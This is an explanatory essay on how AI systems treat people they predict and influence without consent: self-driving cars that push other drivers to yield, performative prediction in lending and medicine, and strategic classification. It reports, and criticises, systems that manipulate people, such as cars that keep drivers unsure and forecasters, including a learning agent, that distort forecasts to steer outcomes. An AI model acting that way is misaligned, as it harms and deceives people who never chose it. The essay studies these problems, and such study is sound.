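# How AI systems should treat people they predict and influence without consent

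## Who is modeled and steered without consenting?

Many AI systems predict and influence people who are not their users. A bank's model scores loan applicants, an AI purchasing agent haggles with a seller, a recommendation algorithm picks what an audience sees, and police software ranks suspects. Few of these people chose the system that acts on them, and most have no way to turn it off. Research on how such systems should treat them has no settled name and draws on machine learning, game theory, economics and ethics.

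### A car that makes other drivers yield

A self-driving car that has to change lanes in heavy traffic can wait for a gap, or it can start to move over, predicting that the driver behind will brake and make room. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner built to do the second. The researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function, a numerical description of what a driver is trying to achieve, from how people drive. The planner assumed that the nearby driver would respond to any move by the car in whatever way that reward function rated best, and it searched for the moves that would work out best for the car given those responses.

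Some of the resulting behavior was not programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. A user study suggested that the planner could influence real people in these ways. The motive was reasonable, because older self-driving cars predicted where others would go and kept out of the way, which made them overly cautious and hard to interpret. A National Academies chapter on the same work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the aim as safer outcomes on the road.

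Later research has mostly examined how much this burdens the other driver and how long it keeps working. In the simulations of *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish car cut in with a small gap and forced the human to brake, while a more courteous one left enough room for the human to hold their speed. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet a car of the 2016 type 36 times each. At first people gave way, but over time they learned to ignore the car or get around it.

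Their solution was a planner that also models how a driver's expectations change from one encounter to the next. Twenty people drove against it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, and by the end it was still slowing them down or crossing ahead of them. The drivers also found it harder to predict than the older planner. The experimenters had partly built in this conflict by rewarding the car for slowing the human down and the human for making progress. But their general definition of influence also leaves out how the person fares. A robot's policy counts as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its starting policy did and the person ends up behaving differently.

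*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured drivers' self-reported comfort around a car that models their beliefs. The car's planner estimates whether a driver believes the car will give way, and a single setting controls how it weighs influence against trust. Moving the setting from influence to trust shifts the planner from moves that keep the driver unsure to moves that are easy to read. Avoiding collisions is a hard constraint at every setting. Thirty people drove 20 merges against each version in a simulator and rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 5 for the trust-only version, 2 for the influence-only version, and 4 for a version that switched between the two modes. The team also ran the switching version on a real vehicle.

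The pushy car has a fair defense. Participants exploited the trust-only version, taking more and more of the road as they learned that it would back down, so other drivers may take advantage of a car that never tries to influence them. Planning that ignores a car's own effect on traffic is also overly conservative, according to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026). In the same tests, though, some planners that relied on their influence overestimated the chance that an approaching vehicle would yield, and crashed into it. A newer approach is to probe first. The car in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) makes small moves of limited risk, which the other driver reads as a commitment to cross first, and the driver yields.

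It is less clear how much of this is used on public roads. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company, has been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". A car can drive assertively without computing its effect on anyone, so this is weak evidence that Waymo uses influence-aware planning. But it does show that a company chooses how assertively its cars behave toward other people.

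### Modeling without steering, and the reverse

The 2016 car both modeled and steered other drivers, two things that are easy to confuse. Modeling means predicting a person's traits, choices or responses. Steering means choosing actions because of the change they will cause in a person's behavior. The older cars that Sadigh and colleagues wanted to improve on only modeled. They predicted other drivers' paths and stayed out of the way.

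Steering without modeling sounds odd, but a blunt rule can do it. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyzed data from 50 drivers who met different simulated cars at an intersection. One type never yielded, whoever had the right of way, and its choice to proceed depended on its own position alone. It crossed first in 185 of 195 trials. Against a car that always yielded, the humans went first in 151 of 199. The researchers built the stubborn car to study people's reactions, not to gain time. A company that adopted the same rule because people give way to it would be steering every driver its cars met, with no model of any of them on board. (Someone at the company would hold the crude general belief that people give way, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

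A system can also hurt people while doing neither. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated self-driving cars that learn which route to take through a city. Each car *i* received the reward

r_i = −e_i − βm_i

where e_i is the car's own travel time and m_i is the extra time its presence costs everyone else. To find m_i, the researchers removed the car and ran the same day again. With β at zero the cars are selfish. In a model of Ingolstadt with 40% self-driving cars, selfish routing raised other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%, and adding the social term cut the increase to 1.1%. The cars worked from estimated travel times on each route, not from predictions about particular people. They could not have changed the humans' choices either, because the simulated humans had stopped learning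 by then and drew their routes from a fixed distribution. The humans just sat in slightly worse traffic.

So a rule against profiling people would miss the car that never yields, and a rule against manipulating them would miss the routing cars.

### One person, several roles

A system's principal is the person or organization it acts for and takes instructions from. Everyone else the system affects is a third party. A bystander shares an environment with the system but does not deal with it, like a pedestrian near a delivery robot. A counterparty deals with it directly, for example by negotiating with it or buying from it. An adversary has aims that conflict with the principal's and works against the principal.

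These labels describe someone's place in a particular deployment. A woman who asks an assistant to find her a flat is its principal. When the letting agency's AI bargains with her over the rent, she is a counterparty even though she is typing into it, because using a system does not make someone its principal. She is a bystander to a delivery robot she passes on her walk home. If her insurer rejects a claim and she tries to overturn the decision, she is an adversary to the insurer's claims software, though she may well be in the right. Roles can also change in seconds. A driver in the next lane is a bystander to a merging self-driving car until they speed up to shut it out.

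### Aligned with whom?

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, has tended to look at only one of these roles. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, quote Paul Christiano's well-known definition, which counts a system as aligned when it tries to do what its operator wants, and point out that the operator may want something that greatly harms other people. Other definitions refer to "our" objectives or "human interests" without specifying whose. LaCroix (2026) raises a similar complaint in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve that. LaCroix extends the word "principal" to include affected people, which emphasizes their place in the problem but blurs the difference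 between being served by a system and being affected by it.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment when its goals fit society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated by whoever benefits. Their examples include surveillance, deceptive selling and unfair discrimination against loan applicants. Another example is a self-driving car that merges and makes a human driver brake. Externalities can also be positive, as when the car backs up to let the human through first.

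An AI system can be socially aligned even if some people lose from it. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system may be worth having even though it displaces some jobs, and that a firm may use AI to take customers from a rival, because society allows competition within rules. They also warn that adding up everyone's welfare can leave out moral considerations that are not about consequences. For example, a lending system could raise total welfare and still treat one applicant in a way that no overall gain would justify.

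*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one of them at another's expense. It can favor the user at society's expense, for instance by letting the user dominate others. It can also favor the developer at the user's expense, or favor society at the user's expense by restricting the user's freedom too much for the sake of a collective goal. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses this scheme to separate developers' duties to users from their duties to society, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) draws on a 2025 version by Gabriel and Keeling that goes through the parties pair by pair.

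This account depends nearly entirely on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues grant that an assistant may favor its user, since that is much of the reason to have one. They doubt that weighing one person's benefit against another's harm is always the right way to settle a conflict, and say that people have rights which new technologies must respect. They look to fair public deliberation for principles that set the proper balance. This seems right as far as it goes, but it somewhat obscures the individual outsider. The pedestrian, the applicant and the rival bidder are all counted as part of "society", and what a society accepts on the whole may not settle what a system owes to one of them.

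### Worse off, and in what sense?

Under both accounts, serving a principal can hurt other people, but neither account establishes how regularly this happens. If the principal's goal stays the same while the system gets better at achieving it, through more accurate predictions or longer planning, does that make third parties worse off in general, only under identifiable conditions, or only by accident?

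If the harm is general, third parties usually lose whenever the system gets better at serving its principal. If it is conditional, someone could name the conditions in advance, such as directly opposed payoffs or a harm that the system's objective leaves out, and check a deployment for them. If it is accidental, the losses come from faults and do not tend to grow as the system improves.

Harm from faulty brakes seems accidental. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use faulty brakes as an example of a failure that can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's occupants. But they also expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms, because a company doesn't bear all of the harm to outsiders. So even accidents can have a systematic cause in the company's incentives. The merging car, by contrast, slows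 the other driver when it works as designed. In the routing experiments of Psarou and colleagues, giving modest weight to other people's time shortened the self-driving cars' own trips too, but the benefit disappeared when the weight grew too large. When many systems each optimize for one principal, the principals themselves can end up worse off than if the systems gave a little weight to others.

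Whether people are "worse off" also depends on the baseline and on what counts as worse. The routing study compares drivers with how they did before the self-driving cars arrived. Comparing them with how they would do alongside a less capable system, or with what they are entitled to, could give different answers.

People can lose welfare, such as time, money or comfort. They can also lose options, as when a car blocks two of a driver's three lanes, even if the driver arrives no later. Formal work on bystander disempowerment is an attempt to measure this kind of loss. And people can be wronged without losing anything. For example, a lender might secretly buy an applicant's medical records, predict from them that she will repay, and approve the loan. She gets the money and keeps all her options, but she still has grounds for complaint.

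A person or firm can also be made worse off without being wronged. A firm that loses customers to a better competitor has no complaint. At an intersection, a driver who waits two seconds for a car with the right of way loses as much time as a driver whose right of way the car ignored, but only the second driver has a grievance. Traffic law settles that case, but there is no such rule for a car that keeps a driver guessing so that the driver goes on yielding. Whether that wrongs the driver depends on which kinds of influence need a person's consent, and theories of consent differ on this.

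## When does predicting people reward changing them?

The merging car slowed other drivers down because that got it through traffic sooner. A model that only has to predict people accurately, such as a bank's default model or a hospital's prognosis model, can also be rewarded for changing them, because outcomes often depend on the forecast. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a bank whose model rates some customers as likely to default. The bank charges them more interest, which makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely.

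Researchers call a prediction performative when publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave it a general mathematical form.

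### Learning and steering

Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from a fixed distribution. The 2020 framework replaces this with a distribution map, which takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives D(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes once that model is in use. The map doesn't specify why the distribution changes. People might face a higher interest rate, take a different road, or alter their applications to game the model.

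Performative risk is a model's expected error on the population as it is after responding to the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is one person's data and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about that person. The parameters θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use this to separate two ways of being good at prediction. Let φ be the model already in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the expected loss of θ on a population D. Then

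PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are now. The bracket measures steering, and it is negative when the new model moves people to where its predictions fit them better.

Training on past data minimizes only the first term. A firm that optimizes over the response minimizes the whole sum, so it will accept a worse fit to people as they are if changing them reduces error by more. To do this, it needs some information about how people respond, which it can get from a model of the distribution map or, as Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power*, from randomized experiments and A/B tests. A/B tests matter because they are so common, and a team that runs several versions of a model on live users and keeps the one with the lowest error is optimizing over the response,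 even if nobody on the team has thought about steering users.

Most organizations also retrain their models as new data come in. If people respond mildly enough and the loss is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable model, one that fits the population it has produced better than any alternative would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since the resulting data never show that another model would fit better. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, but it may not be stable, so another model might fit the data it produces better. Retraining also changes people, but by the earlier definition it isn't steering, because the organization doesn't choose the model in order to change them.

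### How much a firm can move people

Whether steering is worth anything to a firm depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power, the largest average change a firm can cause in a population by its choice of algorithm:

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's data now, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm deployed algorithm f. The investigator chooses how to measure the distance between z(u) and z_f(u). For a video platform, it could be the change in hours viewers spend on a certain kind of video. The supremum corresponds to the algorithm with the largest average effect.

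They then prove a limit on what steering can gain. If θ_SL is the model trained on past data and θ_PO is the performatively optimal one,

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP

where L_z measures how sharply the loss can change when a person's data change. With P at zero, the model trained on past data is already as good as any. The reason is fairly simple: if no available algorithm moves people much, D(θ) and D(φ) are nearly the same population, and the steering term is close to zero whatever the firm does. The limit works in one direction only. A powerful firm may gain from steering, but it could also have a loss function that gives it nothing to gain.

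Hardt and colleagues study what raises and lowers this power using a model in which people will spend effort to get a favorable decision, up to what the decision is worth to them. A single cutoff for everyone changes only some people's behavior, because those who already pass have no need to change and those far below don't find it worthwhile. A firm that can fully personalize its decisions can set each person's cutoff as high as that person would be willing to reach, which gives the firm the most power the model allows.

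Competition reduces a firm's power to change people. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and people choose the better deal, each firm's power at equilibrium is zero. Each has already lowered its bar as far as it can without losing money, and if one raises its bar, people go to the other firm instead of changing themselves. Even a monopolist's power shrinks as people's alternatives to its service improve.

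This is encouraging for loan applicants who can choose among several banks, but it helps people much less when they never chose the system. A suspect can't switch to a police force with different software, and a patient in intensive care won't look elsewhere for a prognosis. The result also depends on firms acting separately. If they collude, their combined power equals a monopolist's.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate Google's performative power over rival price-comparison sites. They report online experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower changed the traffic to it by as much as 66%. They assume, for illustration, that a site gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. After reducing the 66% by a fifth to allow for the weaker second position, they calculate that Google can influence about 30%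 of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The European Commission did find that up to 82% of traffic to such sites came through Google search in 2012.

### Why accuracy favors predictable people

Power lets a firm steer people, but it doesn't explain why a firm that cares only about accuracy would want to. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) derives a reason from squared error, one of the most common loss functions.

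Take an event that either happens or doesn't, and write z = 1/2 if it happens and z = −1/2 if not. Let the probability that it happens be 1/2 + p, so that p is the probability minus one half. The forecast θ is on the same scale, which means that θ = 0.2 is a forecast of 70%. The average value of z is p, and z² is always 1/4, so

E[(θ − z)²] = θ² − 2θp + 1/4 = (θ − p)² + (1/4 − p²)

The first term is the forecaster's mistake about the probability. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. It is largest for a coin flip (p = 0) and vanishes when the event is certain either way. If the forecast has no influence on p, the second term is a constant and the best forecast is the true probability. If it does have influence, the forecaster can also reduce the loss by pushing p away from zero, that is, by making people more predictable. (Some other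 ways of scoring forecasts remove this incentive.)

Tsoy and colleagues let the outcome respond to the forecast in a straight line:

p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s

where s is what p would have been without any influence, and α is the strength and direction of the feedback. When α is positive, the forecast pulls the outcome toward itself. Their example is a drug that works a little better when patients expect it to. Putting this into the loss and minimizing gives

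θ* = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α)

as long as α is below 1/2 and the answer lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

Suppose α = 0.25 and s = 0.2, so the event's undisturbed probability is 70%. A naive forecaster, who reports the observed frequency, forecasts 70%. The probability stays at 70%, and the loss is 0.210. The forecaster who minimizes performative risk sets θ = 0.75 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.3, a forecast of 80%, even though a forecast of 70% would have been exactly truthful. The probability moves to 72.5% (p = 0.225), and the loss falls to 0.205. Measured on the old population, the move from 70% to 80% raises the loss by 0.010, which is the learning term. The resulting change in the population lowers the loss by 0.015, which is the steering term.

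The effect on people is small here, at 2.5 percentage points, but the forecast is off by 7.5 points. Stronger feedback increases both the effect and the error. With the same s, once α reaches 0.375, the best forecast is 100%, even though the event then happens about 81% of the time.

The direction of the push matters a great deal to the people being predicted, but the forecaster gains equally from either direction. The formula is symmetric around one half, so an event with an undisturbed probability of 30% gets a forecast of 20%, which lowers its probability to 27.5%. If the event is repaying a loan, the forecasts make likely repayers slightly more likely to repay and likely defaulters slightly more likely to default.

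A system can learn to influence people through its forecasts without being told to. Tsoy and colleagues also ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm that started out not knowing how strongly people would respond to its forecasts (α = 0.15), with an undisturbed probability of 70%. After some exploration, its forecasts converged to the values the theory predicts. For these settings, that is a forecast of about 74% for an event that then happens a little under 71% of the time.

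Timing can remove the incentive, but not reliably. If a firm updates its model so often that each forecast is scored before people react, a forecaster who cares only about the current round has no reason to distort it. The incentive returns if the forecaster also cares about the next round. With α = 0.25 and the next round weighted at 0.9, the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues give an opening forecast of about 75% for an event whose probability is still 70%. The forecaster accepts a worse score now to make the population more predictable later.

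This analysis assumes a single yes-or-no event and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues argue that a straight line approximates any weak response, and that the split between error and uncertainty holds for a broad class of distributions. So I expect the direction of the incentive to carry over to more realistic cases better than its size.

### When the naive forecaster distorts more

Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to create negative feedback. If an app tells drivers that a road is clear, they take it and fill it up. This reverses the comparison between the two forecasters. The table uses the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues, with an undisturbed probability of 70% throughout.

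| Feedback | Forecaster | Forecast | What the probability becomes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (α = 0.25) | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Positive (α = 0.25) | Risk minimizer | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| Negative (α = −0.25) | Naive | 70% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Negative (α = −0.25) | Risk minimizer | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |

With negative feedback, the naive forecaster is wrong by ten points and moves the outcome by ten points. The risk minimizer is wrong by 2.5 points and moves the outcome by 7.5. Its forecast still isn't quite honest. A forecast of 62% would have matched the outcome exactly, but the risk minimizer goes slightly lower because that keeps the event a little more predictable.

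Retraining improves the naive forecaster. If each round starts afresh, its forecasts settle at that truthful 62%, though the outcome is still slightly further from 70% than with the minimizer. Optimizing over the response has its own problems when feedback is strong and updates are rapid, because the best policy in the model is then to swing between extreme forecasts, which sends traffic back and forth between two roads.

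A rule that forbade firms from taking their own influence into account would stop them from deliberately pushing people under positive feedback, but under negative feedback it would leave people with worse forecasts and larger disturbances.

### Calibrated, and nearly as wrong as possible

A natural safeguard is to require calibration, which means that 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The risk minimizer who predicts 80% when the actual rate is 72.5% would fail this test. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts are always achievable, even when people react to them in abrupt and unknown ways, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently. This answers Morgenstern's doubt. But Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have nearly the worst possible performative risk.

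The construction needs only one event and no information about individuals. The event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single forecast matches the event's probability. But a forecaster who randomizes evenly between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and any test that varies smoothly with the forecast will show at most a negligible error. The event is then close to a coin flip, so the expected squared error is about 1/4, essentially the maximum. A forecaster who always said 0, or always said 1, would have an expected squared error of 0.01.

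This is an existence proof about a population that follows forecasts very closely, and it doesn't show that calibrated models usually do badly. Perdomo takes it to mean that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That is right if accuracy is the goal, but the population also has a stake in which outcome occurs. If the event is repaying a loan, one of the two optimal forecasters makes nearly everyone repay and the other makes nearly everyone default, yet both have the same performative risk. The calibrated forecaster scores badly and leaves people with even odds of repaying, which is much better for them than the second optimum and much worse than the first.

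### A prognosis that comes true

Medicine has some of the clearest cases, because doctors often use a prognosis to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, the center decides to treat only the patients expected to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and the model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. The center stops treating these patients, even though radiotherapy was helping them, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

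The usual check on such a model makes this look like a success. That check is often the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumors and 70% of them survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumors, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. When the center treats everyone, the AUC is about 0.60. After it withdraws treatment from patients with fast-growing tumors, the AUC rises to 0.70 because more of them die, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

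Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two patient groups and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, it happened without extreme treatment effects. They also find the reverse case, in which a model helps the patients with the worst outlook, the groups become harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would lose a model that worked. The meaning of a change in AUC depends on who received treatment before. If the cancer center had previously treated nobody, the same rise would have been good news.

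A calibration check does catch the problem in the invented example, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients of whom 30% now survive. But it would also flag a model that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either hasn't changed treatment or has changed it only where treatment made no difference. A model that starts out calibrated and improves outcomes by changing treatment will therefore be miscalibrated after deployment.

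Retraining can then hide the evidence of harm. A model retrained on the new records would predict 30% survival for the fast-growing tumors, so the center would keep withholding treatment and the prediction would remain accurate. In the terms used above, the harm has become performatively stable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, it may exclude patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Even if the technology later improved enough that it might well save some of them, the hospital would have no way of noticing.

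A forecast can also fulfill itself without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died just as soon with it. The doctors can't tell this case from one in which treatment would have worked, so neither they nor the next patient's family can learn from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomized trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and measure patients' outcomes rather than the model's accuracy.

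### Which outcome becomes predictable

Some predictions are meant to help people prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts a mortality model, whose forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care, with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A readmission forecast prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays home and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

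*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses German labor-market records to study a case in which a model predicts which job seekers are at risk of long-term unemployment, and those at high risk are more likely to get a place in job training. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. As more people go into training, the guarantee on how well the model will generalize gets weaker. A job center that judged its model by accuracy alone would have a reason to help fewer people.

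The negative-feedback rows of the table show how this could happen. Suppose the event is long-term unemployment, with an undisturbed probability of 70%, and a higher forecast leads to more training. The naive forecaster predicts 70%, and unemployment falls to 60%. The risk minimizer predicts 60%, so fewer people get training and unemployment falls only to 62.5%. The risk minimizer is more accurate and disturbs the population less, but it leaves job seekers worse off.

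Whether making people more predictable helps or harms them depends on the outcome being predicted. Under positive feedback, a forecaster who makes a likely recovery more likely helps patients, while one who makes a likely default more likely harms borrowers, even though the gain in accuracy is the same. An accuracy objective doesn't distinguish between good and bad outcomes. It rewards pushing people toward whichever outcome was already more probable, which tends to help those who were doing well and hurt those who weren't.

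A designer can instead write an objective that rewards the outcome itself. Perdomo notes that the framework allows this, so a lender could train a model to increase repayment rather than to forecast it accurately. That would bring the lender's interest closer to that of the borrowers it accepts. It wouldn't help the applicants the lender rejects, because the lender avoids any risk of default by not lending to them.

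## Who pays when an institution guards against gaming?

A lender that trains its model to raise repayment still has to turn some people down, and people who expect a refusal can try to raise their scores. They can pay off a debt, which makes them more creditworthy. They can also do what researchers call gaming, which is raising the score without becoming more creditworthy, for example by opening several credit cards because the scoring formula rewards it. When many people game a score, it predicts repayment less well, and the lender has a reason to require a higher score for approval.

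Strategic classification means classifying people who can change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and three colleagues set out in 2016, the institution publishes its rule first. Each person then finds the least burdensome change that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth at least the effort or expense. (The work on performative power borrows this assumption about effort.) The institution anticipates this and picks the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

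Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, calls guarding against gaming the robustness perspective, which takes the institution's side and treats every change people make as gaming. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, examined the burden this places on people who deserved approval. Creditworthy people also open credit lines to raise their scores, so it would be odd to treat everyone who games a score as the lender's adversary.

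### Why accuracy costs applicants more

Social burden is the expected cost that people who deserve a positive decision would have to pay to get one:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1]

Here x is a person's real features, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing them to x′, and y = 1 means the person would repay. The minimum runs over every x′ that the rule f accepts.

The theorem requires costs to be outcome-monotonic. This means that people can make themselves look less likely to repay a loan at no cost, but looking more likely to repay has a cost that grows with the size of the increase. Milli and colleagues' intuition is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

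If applicants did not adapt to the lender's rule, the most accurate cutoff would be a repayment probability of 0.5, the naive cutoff. Milli and colleagues prove that once applicants adapt, any rule more accurate than the naive one also has a higher social burden. Accuracy then peaks at a cutoff τ* at or above 0.5, while the burden never falls as the cutoff rises. Going past τ* would make the lender less accurate and cost applicants money, so the only cutoffs worth considering lie between 0.5 and τ*. Within that range, the lender prefers τ*, which puts the highest burden on people who would repay.

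The proof first shows that every rule is equivalent to a cutoff on repayment probability. People who alter their features choose the cheapest profile the rule accepts, which under these costs is the one with the lowest repayment probability. A complicated model therefore admits the same people, at the same cost, as a cutoff at that probability.

At a cutoff of 0.5, everyone able to reach it gets a loan, including people whose real chance of repaying is below half. Raising the cutoff shuts out the least likely repayers first, so accuracy improves until the least likely repayer who can still reach the cutoff has a real chance of one half.

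Finally, a higher cutoff is further away for everyone below it, so nobody needs less effort to reach it. If accuracy changed, someone who used to get in no longer does. Everyone has at least some chance of repaying, so some people in that position would have repaid, and they now need more effort to get in. The average effort required of people who would repay therefore goes up.

### A lender raises its cutoff

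Suppose applicants' true repayment probabilities p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising one's apparent probability by d costs 5d, and a loan is worth 1, so applicants will raise theirs by up to 0.2 to get a loan.

With the cutoff at 0.5, everyone whose true probability is at least 0.3 gets a loan. The lender is right about the 45.5% of applicants who are above 0.3 and repay, and the 25.5% who are below 0.3 and would have defaulted, for an accuracy of 71%. With the cutoff at 0.7, only people with a true probability of at least 0.5 get a loan, and the accuracy is 37.5% + 37.5% = 75%.

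For the burden, the density of p among people who would repay is 2p, because likelier repayers make up more of that group. So

B(τ) = ∫₀^τ 5(τ − p) · 2p dp = 5τ³/3

which is about 0.21 at a cutoff of 0.5 and about 0.57 at 0.7.

| Cutoff | Accuracy | Social burden | Repayers who get in free | Repayers who pay to get in | Repayers shut out | Defaulters who get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.21 | 75% | 16% | 9% | 49% |
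| 0.6 | 74% | 0.36 | 64% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.57 | 51% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

The cutoff of 0.7 admits exactly the people the lender would have admitted if gaming were impossible, so the lender's accuracy is back to 75% and it has recovered everything it lost to gaming. But applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 now spend an average of 0.5, half the value of the loan, to get a loan they would otherwise have got without spending anything. A cutoff of 0.6 would give the lender three of the four points of accuracy for less than half of the added burden.

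Some of the 0.57 is money that nobody spends. An applicant with p = 0.1, for example, would have to pay 3 for a loan worth 1, and so goes without the loan. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it doesn't depend on how people respond, but they show that the trade-off also holds for people's benefit minus what they spend. In the example, that falls from 0.84 to 0.64 for the average repayer.

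The lender's gain harms applicants under conditions that the theorem specifies in advance, even though nothing in the lender's model is faulty.

### The gap between groups

The burden can also be heavier for one group than for another. Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap, and they prove that in two situations it widens as the cutoff rises.

In one case, deserving members of a group appear less qualified than they are. For example, grammatical errors in a job application suggest carelessness, but non-native speakers make them for another reason, so qualified non-native speakers get lower scores than equally qualified native speakers. If the group's deserving members have lower scores across the whole range, then under a mild condition on costs, the gap is positive and grows as the cutoff rises.

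In the other case, the groups look identical but the same change costs one group more. If its costs are κ times as high, the gap between the groups' burdens is (κ − 1) times the better-off group's burden. With κ = 2 in the lending example, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 widens the gap from 0.21 to 0.57.

Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 credit scores of the kind FICO made standard in American lending, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require about 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Among those who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers all along the scale. The researchers then assumed that each extra point is equally hard to gain and calculated the gap between the two groups at every cutoff. The gap widened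 as the cutoff rose, and it widened faster when points were harder to gain. It widened faster still when they assumed that points are harder for Black borrowers to gain, which is plausible because one way to reduce debt is to earn more, and there is a persistent racial wage gap.

The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs are assumptions, and the study includes no observations of anyone gaming a score. The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. If the gap is measured in net benefit, the disadvantaged group still does no better than the other group, but the gap doesn't necessarily grow as the cutoff rises.

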